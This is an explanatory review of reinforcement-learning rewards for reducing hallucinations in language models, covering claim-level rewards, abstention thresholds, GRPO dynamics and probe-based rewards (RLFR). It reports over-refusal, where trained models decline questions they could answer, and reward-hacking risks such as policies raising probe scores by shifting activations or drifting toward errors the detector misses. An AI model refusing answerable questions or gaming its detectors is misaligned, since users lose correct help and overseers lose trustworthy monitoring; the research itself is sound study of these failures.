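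Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, reward individual claims. In their method, reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH), the model being trained splits its own response into claims, compares each with retrieved documents and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. The reward for a claim depends on both the comparison and the rating, so the model is penalized more for a false statement about something important than for a false aside. RLFH assigns this reward to the token where the claim ends. A separate bonus for informative sentences discourages the model from saying too little.

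Wen and colleagues compared giving feedback on each claim with giving the same feedback on each sentence or on the whole response. Across three datasets, the average factual precision of Llama 3.1 8B was 63.9% before training, 64.7% with one reward per response, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per claim. For Qwen2.5-7B the gain was smaller, from 63.8% to 66.8%, and the model also answered fewer biography requests (59%, down from 73%) and made fewer correct claims per biography (17.5, down from 20.9).

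Using the model as its own judge removes the need for a second model, but it risks the model approving its own mistakes. A separate Qwen model supplied the precision scores, so the measured gains don't come from the model being lenient with itself. When a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's claims during training instead, Llama's biographies shrank from 17.6 correct claims to 6.8. They had 17.3 when Llama judged itself.

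### Keeping a model able to write fiction

A model that learns to avoid unsupported statements may become worse at tasks where invention is the point. The strict reward in Wang and colleagues' experiment halved Qwen's creative-writing win rate. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, train on both kinds of task and make the reward for good writing conditional on the facts:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if the detector finds no hallucination}\\ -h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

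Here $h$ is the share of the text that the detector marks as hallucinated. The detector is a version of Qwen3-4B that Yu and colleagues at Huawei trained on RAGTruth. The detector also supplies $R_{\text{writing}}$ by comparing the response with a reference. A summary with an invented detail gets no reward for its style, whereas in a simple average good style could outweigh the error.

At the start of training, about 95% of the prompts ask for creative writing. That share falls smoothly to 5% as summarization tasks and questions about supplied documents replace the creative prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Its last two columns are scores on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding requests for which a language model grades the responses.

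| Reward | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative writing | Other hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training for faithfulness alone nearly halved the creative-writing score, and training for writing alone more than tripled the rate of hallucinated summaries. HARPO improved on the untrained model in every column. Its clearest advantages were on summaries and other hard prompts, but it did not beat the simple average at creative writing.

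The order of the training data mattered at least as much as the conditional reward. With a fixed mixture of tasks throughout training, 4.1% of summaries contained hallucinations. When the order was reversed so that creative writing came last, the creative-writing score rose to 34.3, but 9.6% of summaries contained hallucinations, more than before training. The tasks used last in training seem to have influenced the model most.

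Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they measured hallucination rates with the same detector that supplied the reward. That detector found only 61% of the RAGTruth summaries that human labellers had marked as containing hallucinations. The fall in the hallucination rate from 7.3% to 1.1% could therefore partly reflect a shift towards errors that the detector misses. The writing scores don't have this problem because they came from a separate judge.

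### What developers disclose

Researchers at Meta, Huawei, Xiaomi and Xiaohongshu took part in these experiments. But the models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and the papers don't show that any of the companies used a factuality reward for a commercial product.

System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, are a more direct source. In the card for GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". This statement doesn't identify the cause of the improvement, which could have come from a factuality grader in training, better data, teaching the model to search or some combination of these.

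## Rewards that allow for "I don't know"

A model can always avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Whether training teaches it to decline depends on how the reward for abstention compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers. Most studies use short questions with one correct answer, so that a grader can mark every response as right, wrong or an abstention.

### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

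*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. The paper proves that, for such facts, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts these one-off details with regularities like grammar, which recur often enough to learn.

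Later training could fix this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although it was told to answer only if it knew. A search engine doesn't change the incentive when the search fails to settle the question. Of ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine also gave no credit for abstaining.

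Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models with this binary reward on Natural Questions. Abstention fell to zero in both, from 6.0% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 32.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models also became more accurate. Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, but Qwen's rose from 44.5% to 63.0% because it now guessed at all the questions it used to decline.

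### How sure a model should be before it answers

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. The expected reward for answering is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)(-c)=p-c(1-p)$$

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A developer who wants the model to answer only above a confidence of $t$ should therefore set $c=t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 0.5, for example, requires a penalty of 1. (The 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

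For any three rewards, the model should answer if

$$p>\frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The formula lets us compare published methods that use different scales. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest three-way reward. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a right answer and 1 for an abstention. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives only a small bonus for abstaining.

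| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Abstaining equals a right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

KnowRL's threshold is approximate because its full reward has two more terms, one for correct format and one for the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. If responses that end in an answer score 0.3 more on these terms than those that end in an abstention, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

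The last row describes the binary retrieval-based reward of Chen and colleagues. No answer can have a chance above 1 of being right, so this reward never favours answering. Only the KL penalty does. In a simple case where the model can choose only whether to answer, the best policy answers with probability $a$, given by

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}=\log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0}-\frac{1-p}{\beta}$$

where $a_0$ is the probability before training. With $a_0=0.95$ and $\beta=0.05$, the model would still answer 72% of the time when $p$ is 0.9, but only 0.1% of the time when $p$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ would remove most of the confident answers too.

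These thresholds describe the best policy under each reward, but training may not get close to that policy. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and it got only five right. A model that knows so little should decline nearly every question under either KnowRL's reward or TruthRL's. Yet it still answered 59% of them after training with KnowRL and 62% after training with TruthRL's reward. KnowRL lowered the share of wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% only because the model abstained more often, since the number of right answers stayed at five.

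### What the rewards do within a GRPO group

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so the effect of an abstention depends on what else the model wrote. In a group of four, for example, the other three responses might be one right answer and two wrong ones.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
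| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

Under the binary reward, the update discourages the abstention exactly as much as the wrong answers. Under the ternary reward, it makes the abstention slightly more probable. (The binary version that Wei and colleagues tested gives −1 instead of 0 for both failures, but the advantages are the same.)

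Under the ternary reward, training makes an abstention more likely when its group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when the reverse is true. This is the 1/2 threshold applied to a small sample. The group above is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer discourages abstention.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer often has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If a group has one abstention and three wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is +1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The advantage is the same when the reward is 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The size of the penalty therefore matters only in groups that contain at least one correct answer, one wrong answer and one abstention.

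### TruthRL with and without retrieval

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. Each cell shows the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Before training | Binary reward | TruthRL |
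|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than 60% in every row, mostly by turning them into abstentions. It also led Llama to give more right answers when the model had documents to read, but Qwen gave slightly fewer with or without documents. The binary reward always produced the most right answers, between 6 and 10 percentage points more than TruthRL.

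The models were selective about when they declined. When Llama answered from memory, the share of its answers that were right rose from 38% to 60%. With retrieval, it declined 84.5% of a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, while the model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. On questions comparing two named things, its right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose by only four points. Learning to decline also did not hurt performance on school mathematics, where accuracy went from 83.0% to 84.6%.

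A comparison with R-Tuning, an older approach, shows why the online reward is useful. Like Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, R-Tuning replaces the answers to questions the model doesn't know with "I don't know" before supervised fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues applied it to Qwen, the model got 9.8% of questions right and 11.3% wrong when answering from memory. TruthRL got almost twice as many right and only slightly more wrong. Adding the "unknown" labels to TruthRL's reward didn't help, possibly because they went out of date during training.

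### Unanswerable questions and shorter answers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions with no possible answer and on questions whose answers it might not know. They made a quarter of their mathematics problems unanswerable, and added trivia questions and requests for long answers. They also removed the KL penalty. After training, the model recognised 74.2% of a test set of unanswerable mathematics problems, up from 5.5%. On ordinary trivia questions, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

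A reward of 0.1 for abstaining favours answering whenever the model has more than a one-in-ten chance of being right. The results roughly fit this. Qwen declined about a quarter of the trivia questions, but about 85% of those on SimpleQA, where it could answer only 2.7% of the questions correctly before training. The models also learned to decline faster than they learned to answer correctly. For MiMo-7B, the other model trained, wrong answers on trivia dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, and most of the gain in right answers came later.

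Whether the trained model said "I don't know" depended on the prompt. In one experiment, half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues left the instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before each conversation.

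For long answers, the reward was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. It also included small penalties for bad formatting and for giving little information, but the answers still got shorter.

| Qwen3-4B | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies from memory | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
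| General factual questions | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The biographies became shorter and more informative, because most of the claims that disappeared were false. On the other two tasks, where most claims were already correct, the answers lost 30% to 45% of their correct claims. The share of biographies without an error rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this overstates the improvement because refusals count as error-free, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests.

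Two attempts to restore the length worked poorly. A bonus for answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's barely raised the number of claims, probably because the judge penalized the errors in the longer originals. A bonus for matching the original number of claims made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three tasks.

### When models refuse too much

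Over-refusal means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. Gao and colleagues found much more of it than Wei and colleagues had when they trained the same two models on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward.

| Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, before training** | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
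| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, before training** | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Qwen's right answers fell by almost half. Over-refusal also spread to other subjects, and Llama's share of right answers on biomedical questions fell from 55.8% to 39.0%.

The cause is the groups that GRPO samples early in training. Gao and colleagues found that, of the groups that affect abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups always reinforce abstention, so the model becomes more cautious before it has had time to improve its answers. In the worst case, with 64 questions per batch, the model soon declined every question. All the rewards in each group were then equal, so learning stopped. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that some reruns of KnowRL ended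 in similar refusals.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why the KL penalty may not prevent this. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer any question, including those it knows. The reward gradient and the gradient of the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its old behaviour, are both proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both gradients shrink together and the model gets stuck. The average reward still rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

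GRPO adds a further distortion once answers are rare. Most groups then contain at most one answer, so the size of the penalty cancels out, as it did above, and any penalty acts like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 should produce a threshold of 0.82, but the model learns a threshold of 0.5 instead. Within ten training steps, a penalised reward made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered.

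KARL tries to avoid the trap by making the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. Abstaining earns 1 if no response is right, and otherwise earns the same as a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, half the data uses the binary reward instead, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. The drawback of KARL's reward is that it favors guessing even when the chance of being right is much lower. Suppose a group has eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer. Abstaining then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above about 0.2.

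This helps to explain why KARL's models gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Llama gained more right answers than wrong ones (7.8 points against 5.2), but Qwen gained more wrong answers than right ones (19.1 points against 14.4). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the Qwen model that declined 83% of questions is better than KARL's.

### Matching the threshold to the cost of an error

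No single confidence threshold suits every user. Someone looking for ideas to check may want a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want no answer unless it is at least 99% likely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the question, the application and the user.

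The choice affects which model looks best. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three different rewards for abstaining and tested the resulting models on CRAG with retrieval. They preferred the neutral reward because the model trained with it scored highest on right answers minus wrong ones. That model was trained to maximise the same score, so the comparison favoured it. The last column counts each wrong answer three times.

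| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The most cautious model becomes the best choice once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times the reward for a right one. When the penalty is three times the reward, it is the only one of the three models that scores higher than a system that declines every question.

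Several methods vary the reward for abstaining from question to question, but this doesn't necessarily move the threshold. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at 1 when all the model's attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Answering still has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above 1/2, though the difference between the two expected rewards is larger. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the reward for refusing at one minus the estimated chance of success. The threshold is again 1/2, before an additional penalty that applies when the model refuses too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) lets the developer adjust the reward for abstaining, which does move the threshold.

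A fixed reward still produces a model with one level of caution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that test prompts state the required confidence and the matching penalty, so that one model can be cautious or bold as the user needs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) applies the idea to training by teaching a single model to follow the stated target.

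Che and colleagues propose leaving the decision to abstain out of training. Their model always answers and also reports a confidence $q$, which earns $1-(Y-q)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when the model reports its actual chance of being right. With a 70% chance, it earns an average of 0.79 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.70 by reporting 1. A separate reward encourages right answers. The developer then hides answers below a chosen confidence, and can set different thresholds for a quiz app and a pharmacy without retraining the model.

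## Rewards read from the model's own activations

A probe reads a model's activations and can score a claim without a search or a second model. This makes probes an attractive source of rewards, because reinforcement learning can require millions of scores. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used probe scores as rewards to train Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

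### Why activations can show doubt that the text doesn't

A language model usually writes a false date as fluently as a true one, but its activations may differ between the two. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activations at the tokens that give the exact answer. The classifier detected errors better than earlier methods, but it generalized only to tasks that required similar skills, which suggests that models have no single internal signal for truth.

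Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, suggests three reasons a model might not act on such a signal. The model may not treat a request as one that needs accurate recall, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident errors because checking facts is hard. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that choose the next word.

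Activations may also be a limited guide to whether a statement is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about a subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, and its activations show that it had little information to draw on. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. This error produces activations much like those of correct recall.

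In one study, Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name of each question's subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the error came from an association with the subject. Existing detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the 7,381 errors without such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the 1,406 errors with one. Errors from associations made up almost 30% of all errors about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, compared with about 1% for those with the fewest. A probe may therefore miss many of the mistakes that models make about well-known people and places.

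### Training a probe to flag invented details

Obeso and colleagues needed long answers full of checkable details to train their probes. They expanded LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, into LongFact++, which has about ten times as many. The new prompts are requests for biographies, citations, accounts of court cases and explanations of specialist topics. The researchers counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or lacked the information to decide. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them.

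Every token in a labelled phrase gets the same label, even if only one is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie entirely in the last two digits. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\Big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Big)$$

$p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The loss $\ell(y,p)$ is $-\log p$ when $y=1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ when $y=0$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 for the rest. The first sum covers every token, while the second uses only the highest score in each phrase $s$. If the probe gives "02" a score of 0.9 and the other tokens in the phrase 0.1, the first sum penalizes all the low scores, but the second adds a loss of only 0.11. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later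 mainly from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, close to the best probe's 0.90. The best probe adds trainable parameters to the model, which can change what it writes, but a KL penalty kept this effect small. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

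A probe attached to one model could also check text written by another, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own model. Much of the signal therefore doesn't depend on the activations of the model that wrote the text. RLFR relies on this, because its reward probes use the activations of a model that didn't write the text being scored.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers. RLFR instead has the model revise a doubtful claim, which leaves the rest of the answer in place.

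### How RLFR trains a model to revise its claims

Prasad and colleagues first built a set of labelled examples. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with a web search. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and there was too little information to judge the rest.

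Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim by maintaining, retracting or correcting it, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. The untrained model maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without adding another. It did better at retracting, and 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

These labels trained four probes, all of which read the activations of the original Gemma:

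| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim |

They are larger than the linear probes described above. Each uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs some tokens more than others. During reinforcement learning, each batch goes through these steps:

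1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts.
2. The localization probe finds the claims in the answers.
3. The classification probe scores each claim, and the system flags those that score at least 0.7.
4. For each of 1,024 flagged claims, the policy writes 32 short revisions, separately from the original answer. Each one maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
5. The original Gemma reads each revision and checks that it is legible, specific and consistent with the chosen action.
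6. The correction or retraction probe scores the revisions that pass.
7. The update reinforces revisions that earn more than the average for the same claim.

In one answer, the trained policy wrote that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens's bid for Alstom's rail signalling business. When revising the answer, the policy wrote that it was not aware of a deal blocked that year and advised the reader to check. The Commission blocked the deal in 2019, so Gemini accepted the retraction.

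An illegible revision earns −0.2, and a vague one earns 0. If $c$ is the correction probe's score and $s$ is the retraction probe's score, the other rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}}=\text{clip}(c,\,0.1,\,0.95),\qquad R_{\text{retract}}=0.65\cdot\text{clip}(s-\lambda,\,0.1,\,0.95)$$

where "clip" raises a value below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers a value above 0.95 to 0.95. A correction that isn't specific enough can earn at most 0.65. The factor of 0.65 keeps the policy from always choosing the easier option, and $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever more than 40% of the revisions are retractions.

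With $\lambda=0.1$, a retraction that scores 0.8 earns 0.46. If a retraction is likely to score 0.8, the policy should attempt a correction only when the correction is likely to score above 0.46. This cutoff is similar to the confidence thresholds for abstaining in the previous section.

Maintaining a claim earns no reward, while even a correction with the lowest probe score earns 0.1. The policy therefore has no incentive to maintain a claim that the detector has flagged by mistake. The reward probes can't teach it to do so either, because their training examples included only revisions of unsupported claims.

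### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

Probes could take their readings from the policy itself, but then training could raise the reward by changing the activations instead of the text. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper from Goodfire, separate the two effects. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi$ the weights of the model that the probe reads. For a text $y$ with probe reward $r_\phi(y)$, the gradient of the average reward is

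$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta r_\phi(y)\right]$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more probable. The second changes the weights so that the same text gets a higher score. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, $\phi$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the second term is zero. A given text then always gets the same score, so the policy can get a higher reward only by writing different text.

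A developer could also read the policy's activations but stop the gradient from passing through the probe. This removes the second term, but the readings can still drift as the policy's weights change. The developer could retrain the probe to keep up, but the forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that frequent retraining could push a model towards activations that no simple probe can read.

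Fel and colleagues compared these choices when training a model to be less harmful. Using a probe on a frozen copy made the output less harmful than using continuously updated probes, for the same usefulness, and left the trained model easier to monitor. In a separate experiment on reward hacking, letting the gradient pass through the probe badly damaged the original detector, although a newly fitted linear probe still worked. Neither experiment measured hallucinations.

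Even with a frozen copy, the policy can find false text that scores well, as a later section discusses. But RLFR seems to have left the policy's activations readable. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among the trained policy's revisions, the policy successfully corrected or retracted 55% of the detected hallucinations, whether the probes read the original model or the policy. A developer can therefore run the finished system without keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

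### What makes up the 58% reduction

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, depends on both the trained model and a correction process at run time. The classification probe checks the answer as the model writes it. When the probe flags a claim, the model writes 32 revisions, and the system chooses one and inserts it after the claim. The model then continues from the revised text.

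| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy without the detector | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Revisions inserted into the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting successful revisions | 7.4 | 13 points |

The reward applied only to revisions, so the 10-point improvement in ordinary answers is a side effect of learning to revise.

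The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from the effect of inserted revisions on the text that follows. A model that has just withdrawn an invented detail is less likely to build on it, and may become more careful in general. Inserting revisions from the untrained Gemma also reduced the number of hallucinations, by about a quarter.

The last row counts the revisions. On average, the policy successfully corrected or retracted 3.1 hallucinations per answer. It also changed 0.9 claims per answer that the detector had wrongly flagged, which Prasad and colleagues count as new errors, so the net improvement is 2.2 hallucinations per answer. The original false claims remain in the text, each followed by words such as "actually, let me check that", so a reader who stops before the revision is still misinformed.

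Without the detector, 48 of the 58 points disappear. Comparing different setups also shows how much the training contributed:

| Setup | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 10% |
| Original Gemma, with detector and inserted revisions | 31% |
| Trained policy, with revisions kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Gemma after SFT, with detector and inserted revisions | 39% |
| RLFR, with one revision per flagged claim | 57% |
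| RLFR, with the best of 32 revisions | 58% |

With the detector and inserted revisions already in place, training raised the reduction in hallucinations from 31% to 57%. The SFT model learned from the same graded revisions as the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues tested it only once. With the detector, it did better than the original Gemma, but its ordinary answers contained as many hallucinations as before.

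Choosing the best of 32 revisions from the trained model added only about one point, so most products could skip this step. The probes were more useful for choosing among the untrained model's revisions. The system first picked the most common action, then the revision with the highest probe score for that action. With 256 revisions per claim, this raised the share of detected hallucinations handled properly from 17% to 34%. When Gemma instead wrote a rating from 1 to 10 for each revision, the share reached only 22%. A single revision from the trained model succeeded 52% of the time, so training helped more than choosing from a very large sample.

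### Missed hallucinations and bad revisions

The detector performed much better in development than in use. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, where Gemini had already marked out the claims to be judged. At run time, the localization probe had to find the claims, and both probes read the trained policy's activations. In answers with inserted revisions, about one in seven of the monitoring system's alarms was false (precision 0.85), and it missed 44% of the hallucinations (recall 0.56).

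The policy corrected 22% of the hallucinations it detected, properly retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Detection and revision together dealt with only about a third of the hallucinations that the policy still produced.

Some bad revisions added a second error. In an answer about early makers of surgical instruments, the policy named one company that seems never to have existed and one real company, Codman & Shurtleff, then dismissed both in its revision. In another answer, it attached invented details to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US tax case, then withdrew the whole case instead of just the details.

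Training also made the policy too willing to accept the detector's flags. When the detector wrongly flagged a claim, the original Gemma left it unchanged in 29% to 44% of cases, but the trained policy changed almost every such claim. This is expected when the reward gives no credit for keeping a claim, and it makes false alarms more harmful.

In about 3% of answers, a bad revision disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a detail, then wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Training didn't include answers with inserted revisions, so the policy hadn't been trained to continue after one.

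### The cost of the rewards and the effects on other abilities

Running the reward system for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, based on 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064 for the same number of scores, at $35 per thousand searches:

$$32{,}768\times 300\times\frac{\$35}{1{,}000}=\$344{,}064$$

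Rewards from Gemini would cost about 90 times as much as rewards from the probes, but the $3,818 for the probes leaves out the Gemini labels used to train them. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and graded about 660,000 revisions, which comes to about $58,000 at the same price per request. Including this reduces the ratio to between five and six to one for a single training run, though a developer can reuse the probes in later runs on the same model. The comparison also assumes that training would take as many examples with Gemini's rewards as with the probes' rewards. If the policy learned faster from Gemini's more accurate scores, the gap would be even smaller.

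The cheapest alternative is to have Gemma judge its own revisions in words, but training with that reward made the policy hallucinate more in an earlier version of the project. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the judge's inability to tell good revisions from bad ones, though they didn't repeat the experiment with the final system.

The trained policy's gain in accuracy didn't come from making fewer claims. Without inserted revisions, its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 for the original Gemma. With revisions, the average was 7% lower, at 59.1, while the number of hallucinations before counting successful revisions was 45% lower. When Gemini compared ordinary answers from the two models, it chose the trained policy's 50.9% of the time.

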